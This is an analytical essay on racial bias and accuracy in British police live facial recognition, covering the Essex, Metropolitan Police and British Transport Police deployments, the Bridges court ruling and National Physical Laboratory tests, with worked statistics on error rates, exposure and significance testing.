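In Essex, a county north-east of London, researchers measured something close to what Hassein feared. Essex Police began regularly using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Corsight had assured the force that American tests ranked its algorithm among the least biased, but Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST had nothing to support the figures.

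In February 2025 researchers from the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past the police cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the force's threshold of 55 on a scale of 100, the software correctly identified 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black people more often than others. Jennings (2026), in the force's own review, *Equality impact assessment*, says that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the list walked past, the cameras would correctly identify ten more of the Black people.

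Four of the six false positives involved Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. If the six were independent, the chance of four or more involving Black participants would be about 3 per cent. They may not have been independent, because the same actors walked past repeatedly. The Cambridge team called the imbalance "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. In a summary for the force, Jennings reported no disparity in incorrect identification, although the evidence is less clear than that.

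The force stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the decision to three false positives in nine days and the Cambridge result. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

Corsight made the software reject small, low-quality faces to prevent false positives. It also altered the algorithm and told the force that this had reduced the racial disparity in correct matches. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), a record of the county's independent advisers questioning the police, describe the adjustments as meant "to reduce the rate of TPIR". TPIR is the true positive identification rate, the share of listed people whom the cameras correctly recognise. Taken literally, this means Corsight narrowed the gap by making its software recognise fewer people. The wording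 may just be careless, but a supplier can close such a gap either by raising the lower rate or by reducing the higher one. The force's assessment gives no new measurement that would show which Corsight did.

A second test was more reassuring for the force. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), scientists ran the software on street footage of 401 volunteers and paid extras filmed in 2022. At a threshold of 55 it recognised 89 per cent of them, including 94 per cent of the Black men and 86 per cent of the white men. The scientists found that this difference was not statistically significant and rated the algorithm equitable at that setting. But a result that chance could explain is not evidence that the gap is zero. The gap of eight percentage points was close to the ten in Cambridge, although the two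 teams disagreed about whether chance could explain their results.

Their findings also had conflicting implications for the threshold. The Cambridge team suggested lowering it, which would catch more wanted people and might narrow the gap in correct matches. But the National Physical Laboratory found that false positives differed significantly between groups at a threshold of 50, so lowering the threshold to narrow one gap could open another. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised Essex not to go above 55, or below 50 without exceptional need. The force stayed at 55, where the Cambridge team had found the gap in correct matches.

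In March 2026 Essex Police announced that it was confident enough to resume live facial recognition, and it did so in April. By late July it had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and made 57 arrests without a false match, according to a Corsight announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The force's revised procedure also lets officers put missing people at "medium risk" on watchlists, which the earlier version did not. Essex Police (2026) attributes that change to a High Court ruling, not to the bias studies, so although the watchlist criteria widened after the bias fix, the fix may not have been the cause.

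### Whether recognition is a benefit or a burden

If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people pass a camera, and the system recognises 55 of the first group and 45 of the second, it makes more errors about the white people because it misses more of them. The extra arrests fall on Black people, even though the system would seem biased against white people if judged only by its error rates. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that an offender who passes these cameras is more likely to be identified if the offender is Black.

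A wanted man can object to uneven enforcement even though he has no right to escape. A speeding driver deserves a fine, but would still have a grievance if the cameras mostly caught red cars. Catching Black and white offenders at equal rates would resolve this grievance, whether police caught more white offenders or fewer Black ones. The first option would mean more arrests, while the second would leave more offenders at large.

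The same ten extra matches affect other people differently. A victim benefits when the camera recognises an attacker who is on the list, and if victims and offenders often belong to the same group, some of that benefit goes to Black victims. The family of a missing Black teenager benefits too. A Black passer-by who is not on the list is not directly helped or harmed by a higher rate of correct matches, but is affected by false positives and by being scanned. Whether better recognition helps or hurts therefore varies among Black people.

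Arrests also depend on who is on the watchlist. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, because officers choose names from crime data and intelligence. If those sources over-represent a group, equal recognition rates will carry that imbalance into the arrests. The choice of streets where the cameras are used may also skew arrests. The force checked its past deployments and found no demographic disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest, but that check provides little evidence about how people got onto the list or whom the cameras missed.

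Essex Police has a good record on false identification, which it calls "the central national concern", but its critics also object to the surveillance itself. Jake Hurfurt, quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026), says that general mass surveillance has no place in a democracy, but that if the police insist on it, it must at least not discriminate. A software update can meet the demand not to discriminate, but the objection to mass surveillance is about use harm, which the force's two bias studies were not designed to measure. Big Brother Watch also disputes the benefit, citing a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. The deployments did lead to arrests, though, and an arrest can matter to a victim even if the crime figures don't change.

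### The people whose faces fix the bias

The engineers in *A Mulching Proposal* evened out their system's performance with data from 3,000 more people, and real companies have also sought faces from groups that their software served badly. Some people in IBM's Diversity in Faces collection sued after journalists revealed that its pictures came from Flickr. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts the case in its summary of an article by Alice Xiang, Sony's head of AI ethics. Xiang adds that developers cannot tell whether a collection is diverse without labelling people by race and sex. Some have instead used measurements of skin colour and skull shape, which Xiang thinks others could misuse, as in the pseudoscience of physiognomy.

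In 2019 contractors working for Google sought face scans from Black homeless people in Atlanta and Los Angeles in exchange for $5 gift cards. The AI Now Institute links this to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that include marginalised people and leave them worse off. The campaigner Malkia Cyril, quoted by MediaJustice, argued that nobody should be trying to improve such an invasive system when the authorities could then more easily use it against people of colour. But Google wanted the scans for unlocking a phone, a use most of its customers would choose. Exploiting homeless people is objectionable whatever the scans are for, but Cyril's objection is much stronger against police cameras than against phone unlocking.

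In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe's government. Amy Hawkins reported in *Foreign Policy* that the deal would give the company images of Zimbabweans' faces, which it could use to improve its system's performance on dark skin. Better pay and proper consent forms would have addressed much of the complaint in Atlanta, but they don't help when a state hands over its citizens' faces and receives the finished surveillance system in return.

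Developers also take faces without permission when they aren't trying to fix bias. In written testimony to Congress, Buolamwini (2019) cited a photo storage app that had used its customers' private pictures to train facial recognition. Fixing bias concentrates this collection on the people whom the system already served worst.

### Why being misrecognised is also a wrong

Xiang argues mainly against people who would rather leave such groups out. Some privacy laws treat it as a harm in itself when a system "sees" a person without consent, but when a system "mis-sees" someone, the law usually offers a remedy only if this causes some further harm, such as discrimination in housing or employment. Yet failures that are trivial on their own can together exclude a person from ordinary life. Xiang describes a day on which a woman's phone, the fare gate, a café's payment system and her office door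 all fail to recognise her. A guard grows suspicious because the system works so well for everyone else. That evening the office lights go out while she is still at her desk, because the sensors have not detected a person.

Xiang also separates training from deployment. A company can train software on a woman's photograph without using it to look for her in a crowd, and the harm of mass surveillance comes mainly from how widely people deploy a system. She admits that the line can blur, for instance when a company keeps retraining a system already in use. Her remedies include a narrow exception to privacy law for bias testing and a right to a minimum standard of performance. She warns that paid selfies tend to look staged and that making synthetic faces usually still requires pictures of real people.

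Her example is persuasive because the woman in it wants every one of those systems to recognise her. Hassein's examples are persuasive because the people in them do not want to be recognised. Both writers can be right, since they are writing about different uses of similar software. The woman's day would also go better if the café took cash, so part of the harm comes from removing the alternatives to facial recognition.

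### When a fix is a good reason for wider use

In some health care programmes, patients benefit from being correctly selected. Many American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm chose patients by predicting their medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were considerably sicker.

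As in *Slurry-as-a-Service*, the problem was the algorithm's target, and checking how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict health as well as cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent.

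In this case, fixing the bias was a good reason to use the system more, both for the patients it had missed and in hospitals that had been wary of it. The main harm was failing to select patients who needed the programme, and those correctly selected were offered care they could decline. Some healthier white patients would lose places if the programme were full, but that is acceptable in a programme for the sickest people.

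One way to tell the two kinds of system apart is to ask whether a person correctly selected by an error-free system would want to be selected. If so, as with the patient or the woman at the fare gate, misses are the main harm, and closing a gap in misses is itself a reason for wider use. If not, fixing the bias only removes an objection, and the system must be justified by what other people gain. That justification can still succeed, as it does for speeding fines, which even drivers who deserve them don't want. Cameras that scan everyone raise a further question, because the people they correctly do not flag gain nothing from being scanned unless the street becomes safer.

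The test applies to each use of a product rather than to the product itself, because one van can do both kinds of work on the same afternoon. The Essex procedure could put a lost child on a watchlist, or an adult who has left a violent partner and been reported missing by that partner. The child would probably want the cameras to find them, but the adult might not.

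## Error rates, the number of people scanned and the total harm

If a police force halves its cameras' false positive rate and then scans three times as many people, it will wrongly flag 50% more people than before. It will also scan three times as many people correctly, which may do harm of its own. How much the total harm grows depends on how the two kinds of harm compare.

Let p be the false positive rate, h the harm of one false positive and u the use harm of one scan. Then:

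harm per scan = p × h + u

total harm = number of scans × (p × h + u)

Suppose h is 100 and u is 0.1, so that a false positive is a thousand times as bad as a scan. (The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio matters.) If p is 1 in 1,000, errors and use each contribute 0.1 to the harm per scan, for a total of 0.2. A fix that cuts p to 1 in 10,000 reduces the error part to 0.01 but doesn't change the use part, so the harm per scan falls to 0.11. Total harm then passes its old level once the force scans more than about 1.8 times as many faces. If u were zero, the force could scan up to ten times as many before that happened.

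| Use harm per scan (u) | Harm per scan, p = 1 in 1,000 | Harm per scan, p = 1 in 10,000 | Break-even growth in scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.1 times |

Even flawless software would raise the break-even point in the third row only to 2, because half of the original harm came from use. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on u. People who think a split-second comparison followed by deletion harms nobody will set u at zero, while those who object to being checked against a wanted list on their way to the shops will set it higher. u may also rise as cameras spread, since one camera is easier to avoid than fifty.

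Actual error rates have fallen much further than in this example. The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) put false alerts in the early London and South Wales trials at no more than 1 in 1,000 faces. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's rate was about 1 in 315,000. At that rate, most of the harm comes from scanning unless a false alert is more than 315,000 times as bad as a scan. Supporters can argue that errors have become a minor problem, and opponents can argue that further gains in accuracy will hardly reduce the harm.

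### Benefits that grow with the scans

The model so far counts only harm, which is unfair to the cameras. A hospital that treats more patients will cause more side effects in total, and nobody thinks this is a reason to treat fewer. If b is the average benefit of a scan, then:

net benefit = number of scans × (b − p × h − u)

More scanning now does more good than harm only if b exceeds the harm per scan. In the example, if b is 0.3, the cameras were worth using even before the fix. If b is 0.05, they are not worth using even after the fix, and wider use adds to the loss. But if b is 0.15, the fix turns a loss of 0.05 per scan into a gain of 0.04, and the force has a good reason to scan more people even though total harm will rise. The break-even figure of 1.8 therefore tests only whether the public suffers less harm than before, and does not limit how far a force should expand.

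This defence assumes that b holds steady as the cameras spread. It could fall, because a force will presumably send its first van where it expects to find the largest number of wanted people. There is little sign of this in London yet. The cameras produced about 660 alerts per million faces in the year to September 2025. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) give a total of some 4.65 million faces scanned by 16 October, and a rate of about 620 alerts per million. The watchlists also grew, from about 16,800 names in January to more than 18,500 in October, which may have kept the number of alerts up.

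The value of an alert is harder to estimate. The 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 work out to about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, more than a quarter of those arrests concerned violence against women and girls. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the cameras, points out that the most common offence was theft. The benefit per scan is the value of an average arrest divided by 3,300, after excluding arrests that officers would have made anyway. The value of an arrest depends on the offence, since many people would accept 3,300 scans to catch a rapist but not to catch a shoplifter.

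Officers also stop people they do not arrest. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counts 925 people whom officers stopped after an alert in 2025 and then let go without further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. False alerts were so rare that nearly all of the 925 must have been correct matches. Some of these stops were probably useful checks on people under court orders, but they still took up those people's time, and a lower false positive rate would not have prevented them.

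### Unequal exposure

Exposure, meaning how often the cameras scan members of a group, matters as much as the error rate. If e is the average number of scans per person in a year, then:

harm per head = e × (p × h + u)

If two groups have the same false positive rate and a harm per scan of 0.11, but members of one pass the cameras once a year and members of the other pass them four times, the annual harm per person is 0.11 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. The difference comes from where the police park the camera van, so engineers can't fix it by changing the software, which already treats the two groups alike.

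Garbett's figures suggest that exposure in London is unequal. In 2025 the force deployed its cameras 145 times in wards where the White share of residents was below the London average, and 86 times in wards where it was above. The totals since 2020 are 263 and 180. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Garbett, which found that more than half of 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, such as Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40 per cent of residents were Black. Some people also pass the cameras far more often than others. By mid-October 2026 the force had used them 30 times that year on North End, a shopping street in Croydon, and twice outside Richmond station.

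These figures are counts of deployments rather than faces, and they describe a ward's residents, who may differ considerably from the people who shop there. Westminster has had more deployments per resident than any other borough, but much of the crowd in Leicester Square lives elsewhere.

The police reply that they send the cameras where there is more crime, and that this makes those communities safer. Force policy defines a hotspot as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command unit. Officers have also told Garbett that arrests made with the cameras do not count towards an area's crime rate, so the cameras should not be creating their own hotspots. Garbett's ward figures are not adjusted for crime, and differences in crime may well explain much of the pattern. But the policy compares each place only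 with the rest of its own command unit, so every part of London has streets that qualify, and it does not set how often the cameras visit each part. It also lets officers rely on intelligence or "operational experience" instead of crime data.

If the reply is right, the extra exposure may be justified, but it still exists. A Black resident of a high-crime area who has done nothing wrong is scanned more often than a white resident of a quiet suburb, but also has more to gain if the cameras catch the local robbers.

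### Ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists 3,147,436 faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. The force advertises the false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which is one in 315,000, or 0.0003 per cent. As a share of alerts, they are one in 208, or about 0.5 per cent. Both rates are low, but the first matters more to a passer-by and the second to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. SW Londoner, using the deployment records, reports that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

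The harm to the ten people was mostly small. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. A false positive can be much worse. In February 2024, before the period the report covers, officers held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime group, for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station. SW Londoner reports that they demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

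Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied, as quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Neither that passage nor the force's announcement specifies the statistical test or the comparison group.

A significance test estimates the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the software treated everyone alike, and the answer depends heavily on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 13.5 per cent, as in London's population in the 2021 census, the chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people is about 4 in a million. If it was 40 per cent, as in Thornton Heath, the chance is about 1.2 per cent. Researchers usually call a result significant when the chance is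 below 5 per cent, so this imbalance would be significant unless nearly half of the people scanned were Black. These calculations already account for the small number of false alerts, so the sample size is not a further reason to dismiss the result. They do assume that the ten alerts were independent, which may be wrong if, for example, one watchlist photograph resembled several passers-by.

The force may have compared the ten with the people who triggered alerts, rather than with everyone who walked past. If half of the 2,077 alerts involved Black people, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is about 5.5 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. But that comparison tests whether an alert about a Black person is more likely to be wrong than an alert about someone else. Even if it isn't, Black passers-by could still face a higher risk of a false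 alert, because they could be triggering more alerts overall, both correct and false.

An outsider cannot settle the matter from the published totals, which do not show how many of the 3.1 million faces belonged to Black people. The system also deletes the biometric data of people who do not match. Census figures for the surrounding ward are a poor substitute on a busy shopping street, but the force could have observers count a sample of the crowd at each site.

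A significant result would not prove that the software was at fault, either. Face-matching software mostly confuses people of the same race, so members of a group that is common on the watchlist have more lookalikes there. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people scanned and 60 per cent of those on the list are Black, and that the software never confuses a Black person with someone who is not Black. Black people would then account for 39 per cent of the false positives, even if the error rate per comparison were the same within each group. A significant imbalance could therefore come from the software, the mix of people scanned, the make-up of the watchlist or chance.

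### Why a small test can miss a real gap

Like the National Physical Laboratory's result for Essex, a finding of no significant difference in London would not show that the gap is zero. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real gap, and with ten errors the power is low. Suppose again that 30 per cent of the people scanned are Black, and that the software gives Black people false positives at twice the rate of everyone else. On average, between four and five of the ten false alerts would involve Black people, but the difference would be significant only if at least six did, which would happen about 29 per cent of the time. The other 71 per cent of the time, the force could truthfully report no significant difference even though the false positive rate was twice as high for Black people.

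Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the size of sample that an audit needs. Applied to this example, with overall error rates close to the force's own, it calls for about 25 million faces to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling. At the pace of 2024–25 that would take eight years. More accurate software makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer errors to compare. (A staged test with volunteers can get round this by running many more comparisons per person, or by lowering the threshold, though it then measures something other than the street.)

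Singh and colleagues also suggest that an organisation auditing its own model might reverse the usual test. An outside critic assumes that the model is fair and looks for evidence against it. A developer who wants to declare the model fair should assume that the gap is larger than some tolerable size unless the data rule that out. A system with ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, would fall far short of passing this test.

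A small sample can also make the overall error rate look too low. Sussex Police called its cameras "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, a force that scanned 180,000 faces would more likely than not have no false alerts. The Sussex result is good news, but it does not show that the cameras there are more accurate than London's.

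The London force's log for 2026 lists 17 confirmed false alerts by mid-October, among about 2,880 alerts. That is about 1 false alert per 270,000 faces scanned, and chance could explain the small difference from the earlier rate. The number of false alerts rose from 10 in a year to 17 in nine and a half months mainly because the force scanned more people. A test for racial imbalance would have more power with all 27 false alerts than with the first 10, but the 2026 log does not record anyone's ethnicity.

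### A trial with one error and no matches

In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the force spent about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The error rate per face was lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but a camera that never reported a match would have had an even lower rate.

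For comparison, the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes the force's own trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, which scanned about 470,000 faces and led to one false alert and more than 170 arrests in six months. The two trials had almost the same error rate, but only the Croydon trial found wanted people.

The British Transport Police said that it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people (quoted in Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). The threshold is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the force's FAQ gives it as 0.64, the same setting as in the Metropolitan Police's log for 2026. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 alert rate, half a million faces would have produced about 330 alerts.

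The watchlist is a more likely cause. The railway force included only people it was interested in, used only its own custody photographs and concentrated on serious offences. During the deployments its officers made 13 arrests without a facial match, for offences such as theft and breach of court orders. They also arrested people who were wanted by other forces and were not on the watchlist. Camera angles or the flow of commuters may also have mattered.

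The force can fairly say that it ran the trial to find out whether the cameras work on the railway, and that a disappointing result is still useful. Crime also fell during the operations, although the force attributes this to wider police activity and more officers being present. On 10 August it announced that the trial would continue until November and extend to Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). The benefit per scan may rise if the force also broadens the watchlist or positions the cameras better. If it only scans more faces against the same list, it will probably still make very few mistakes but find hardly anyone.

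## Police facial recognition in Britain, from a court defeat over untested bias to national use

The Metropolitan Police now set their cameras' threshold at 0.64, which is cautious. In 2023 scientists tested software from NEC, the force's supplier, and found no false positives at that threshold. Police had commissioned the test after the 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, and they have used the cameras far more since. This makes Britain a good case for examining the claim that fixing bias leads to wider use. Police also search stored images against a national database, but the history of those searches fits the claim much less well.

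### What the court told the police to repair

South Wales Police began trying out live facial recognition in 2017. In about 50 deployments over two years, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. They probably scanned the face of Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near them on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arms fair in March 2018. With support from the campaign group Liberty, Bridges took the force to court. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal, according to its *Press Summary* (2020).

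One of the three concerned the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 obliges a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Parliament created the duty's original version after an inquiry into how the police handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. The Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that an authority must consider the effects on different groups before it adopts a policy and while the policy runs. If it lacks the information to do this, it must take reasonable steps to get it.

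The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this part of the claim, because nobody had shown that the force's software was biased. The appeal judges thought this put "the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make an authority check for bias. The force had not done so in any useful way. One of its officers reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018 and found that white northern Europeans accounted for 98 per cent of the correct ones and 98.5 per cent of the false ones. He saw no bias in these figures. But the system deletes the data of people who walk past without triggering an alert, so he didn't know their ethnicity and could not calculate a false positive rate for any group. London's false alerts are hard to interpret today because the same data is missing.

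The force also relied on a statement from NEC that its training photographs came from people of many ethnicities. NEC would not release the details, and the force had obtained the statement to defend the lawsuit, not to find out whether the software was biased. Having officers check every match before anyone acts on it did not help the force's case either. The judges noted that people also make mistakes in recognising strangers, and an officer's check does not show whether the software is biased.

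The court found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. A force can correct that failure by commissioning a proper test. If the test showed a gap in accuracy between groups, the equality duty alone would let the force keep using the software, as long as it had weighed the gap honestly.

Bridges also won on two other grounds, both unrelated to bias. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to take the cameras, and the force had wrongly assumed in its data protection assessment that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. He lost on the ground closest to use harm, that the cameras interfered disproportionately with private life. The judges weighed the potential benefits of the whole programme, which they accepted were great, against the impact on Bridges alone,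 which they accepted was minor. The number of people scanned therefore hardly affected their decision, although it matters greatly to the total harm.

Under the judgment, a police force could therefore scan as many people as before once it had written clearer rules, redone its assessment and investigated bias.

### The 2023 test

In 2021 the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding to test facial recognition, and with South Wales Police they hired the National Physical Laboratory. Mansfield (2023) describes the work in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In July and August 2022, actors, extras and police cadets walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge at every pass, so they knew who should appear in the footage. The scientists later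 ran the footage through NEC's software twice, once against a list without these people to count false positives, and once against a list that included them to count misses.

London's watchlists then held fewer than 10,000 faces. Mansfield used about 178,000 because a short list would have produced too few errors to compare, and included equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. The table shows how many participants the software wrongly matched at least once. White people made about 45 per cent of the walks, Black people 29 per cent and Asian people 26 per cent.

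| Threshold | Listed people recognised | White people wrongly matched | Asian people wrongly matched | Black people wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a setting of 0.56, two thirds of the people the software wrongly matched were Black. Mansfield found the imbalance statistically significant at 0.58 and below but not at 0.60, NEC's default, and advised police to stay at 0.60 or above where they could. At 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000 names, the software would wrongly flag about 1 passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version had wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 even with a shorter list, so NEC had made its software more accurate overall, whether or not it had narrowed the racial gap.

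The result at 0.60, which Mansfield called "equitable", came close to showing a statistically significant difference between Black women and everyone else. After the scientists relaxed the rules for which faces in the video the software would process, it recognised Black women 83 per cent of the time and everyone else 90 per cent. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 5.1 per cent of the time, just above the laboratory's 5 per cent limit for significance. Under the same relaxed rules, the software wrongly matched seven people, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. If everybody ran the same risk, a group of seven would include no white people about 1.5 per cent of the time. Mansfield reported no significant imbalance, and picking out that comparison after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Seven people are too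 few to show whether the risk differed by race.

The result at 0.64 is more reassuring because the software made no false matches, so none could fall unequally on different groups, even with a watchlist many times longer than London's. The Metropolitan Police have therefore used a stricter setting than the laboratory asked for. Based on the test's figures, this setting misses about six more of every hundred wanted people who walk past.

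### How the police used the result

South Wales Police drew a stronger conclusion than the scientists had. When the laboratory's report came out in April 2023, the force announced that there was "no risk" of the technology breaching equality requirements through bias and that deployment "will now resume", according to South Wales Chronicle's *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed* (2023). The summary in the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* states only that at some settings the differences between groups are not significant. That May, Mansfield told MPs that "you could never show that there is no bias", as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

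This is the clearest British example of a bias test leading to wider use. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the force paused its cameras after the judgment and brought them back on the basis of the test. Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition* adds that the government had also amended the national code for surveillance cameras in August 2021, and the force had rewritten its own policies, both to address the court's complaint about discretion. The force had already started using the cameras again before it had a test result. Jacques (2022), in *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, describes its plan for trials in Cardiff city centre to check for bias.

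For Chief Constable Jeremy Vaughan, the test removed an obstacle to using facial recognition. He said it reinforced a "long-standing belief" that the technology was a force for good.

In London the link is weaker. Both forces said the study gave them the confidence to resume using the cameras, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. But the Metropolitan Police had already used them on Oxford Street and Piccadilly in 2022, and the laboratory got most of its footage from those deployments. After the study, the force did not use them much more at first. Lindsey Chiswick, then its director of intelligence, told the MPs in late May 2023 that it had sent out camera vans six times that year, including for the King's coronation, and made two arrests. In 2025 it deployed the cameras more than 230 times, so something other than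 the test must explain why most of the growth came so much later.

The police partly explain their deployments by pointing to crime. When Chiswick discussed a deployment in Croydon on 7 December 2023, she cited the borough's murder rate, knife crime and night-time economy, Computer Weekly reported. South Wales Police said around the same time that it had deployed its cameras 14 times in a year and scanned 819,943 people without an error. Before the judgment, it had deployed them more often but scanned fewer people.

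The MPs also questioned Chiswick and Mansfield about matters the test did not cover. Dawn Butler asked about the ethnic make-up of the watchlists. Chiswick replied that officers chose names by type of crime and deleted each list within a day, and that counting ethnicity served no policing purpose. "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?" Butler asked. The laboratory's results could not answer her question because the laboratory had deliberately used a balanced list. Graham Stringer asked whether arrests had risen against a baseline. Chiswick answered that this was not really the purpose of the tool, but that the people arrested would otherwise still be at large.

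Chiswick's best argument was that an officer at Waterloo station trying to remember ten photographs from a briefing will fall back on instinct, and that software removes some of that human bias. The argument holds for ten photographs, but no officer could search a crowd for 10,000 people from memory.

Some outside experts doubted that the result would apply to other systems or versions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called the laboratory's work "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) still argued that the report confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could only mitigate, and that the cameras amounted to "suspicionless mass surveillance" whatever their settings. Its legal and policy officer, Madeleine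 Stone, warned that an error rate of 1 in 6,000 could mean tens of thousands of false matches across the country. London's actual rate has been far lower. Her complaint that no British law mentioned the technology has held up better. A House of Lords committee later told the Home Secretary that the government "should not wait" for the courts to test the cameras' legality again, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed*.

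### The fix that police chiefs reversed

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Detectives search it around 25,000 times a month for faces from CCTV, doorbell cameras or social media. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this system says that officials commissioned the test in the winter of 2023 "alongside work to significantly increase" facial recognition searching. They therefore planned to expand its use before they knew how the software treated different groups.

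The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports large differences between ethnic groups in the errors made by the database's software, from the German firm Cognitec. Scientists took good photographs of the people from the 2022 street test and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was not in the database, a threshold of 0.8 produced false positives in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but misses then differed between groups. The software failed to find 13 per cent of the Black people who were in the database,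 9 per cent of the white people and 2 per cent of the Asian people.

A false positive here mainly threatens a stranger in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the CCTV still, who is put on a list of possible suspects. The risk to each group therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm. If police searched equally for every group at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37 per cent of the wrong faces at the top of the list. If the searches matched the mix of people whom police arrest, the figure would be 9 per cent. The scientists concluded that the choice of searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The choice of searches does matter, but Black women accounted for only about 1 per cent of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the wrong faces would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

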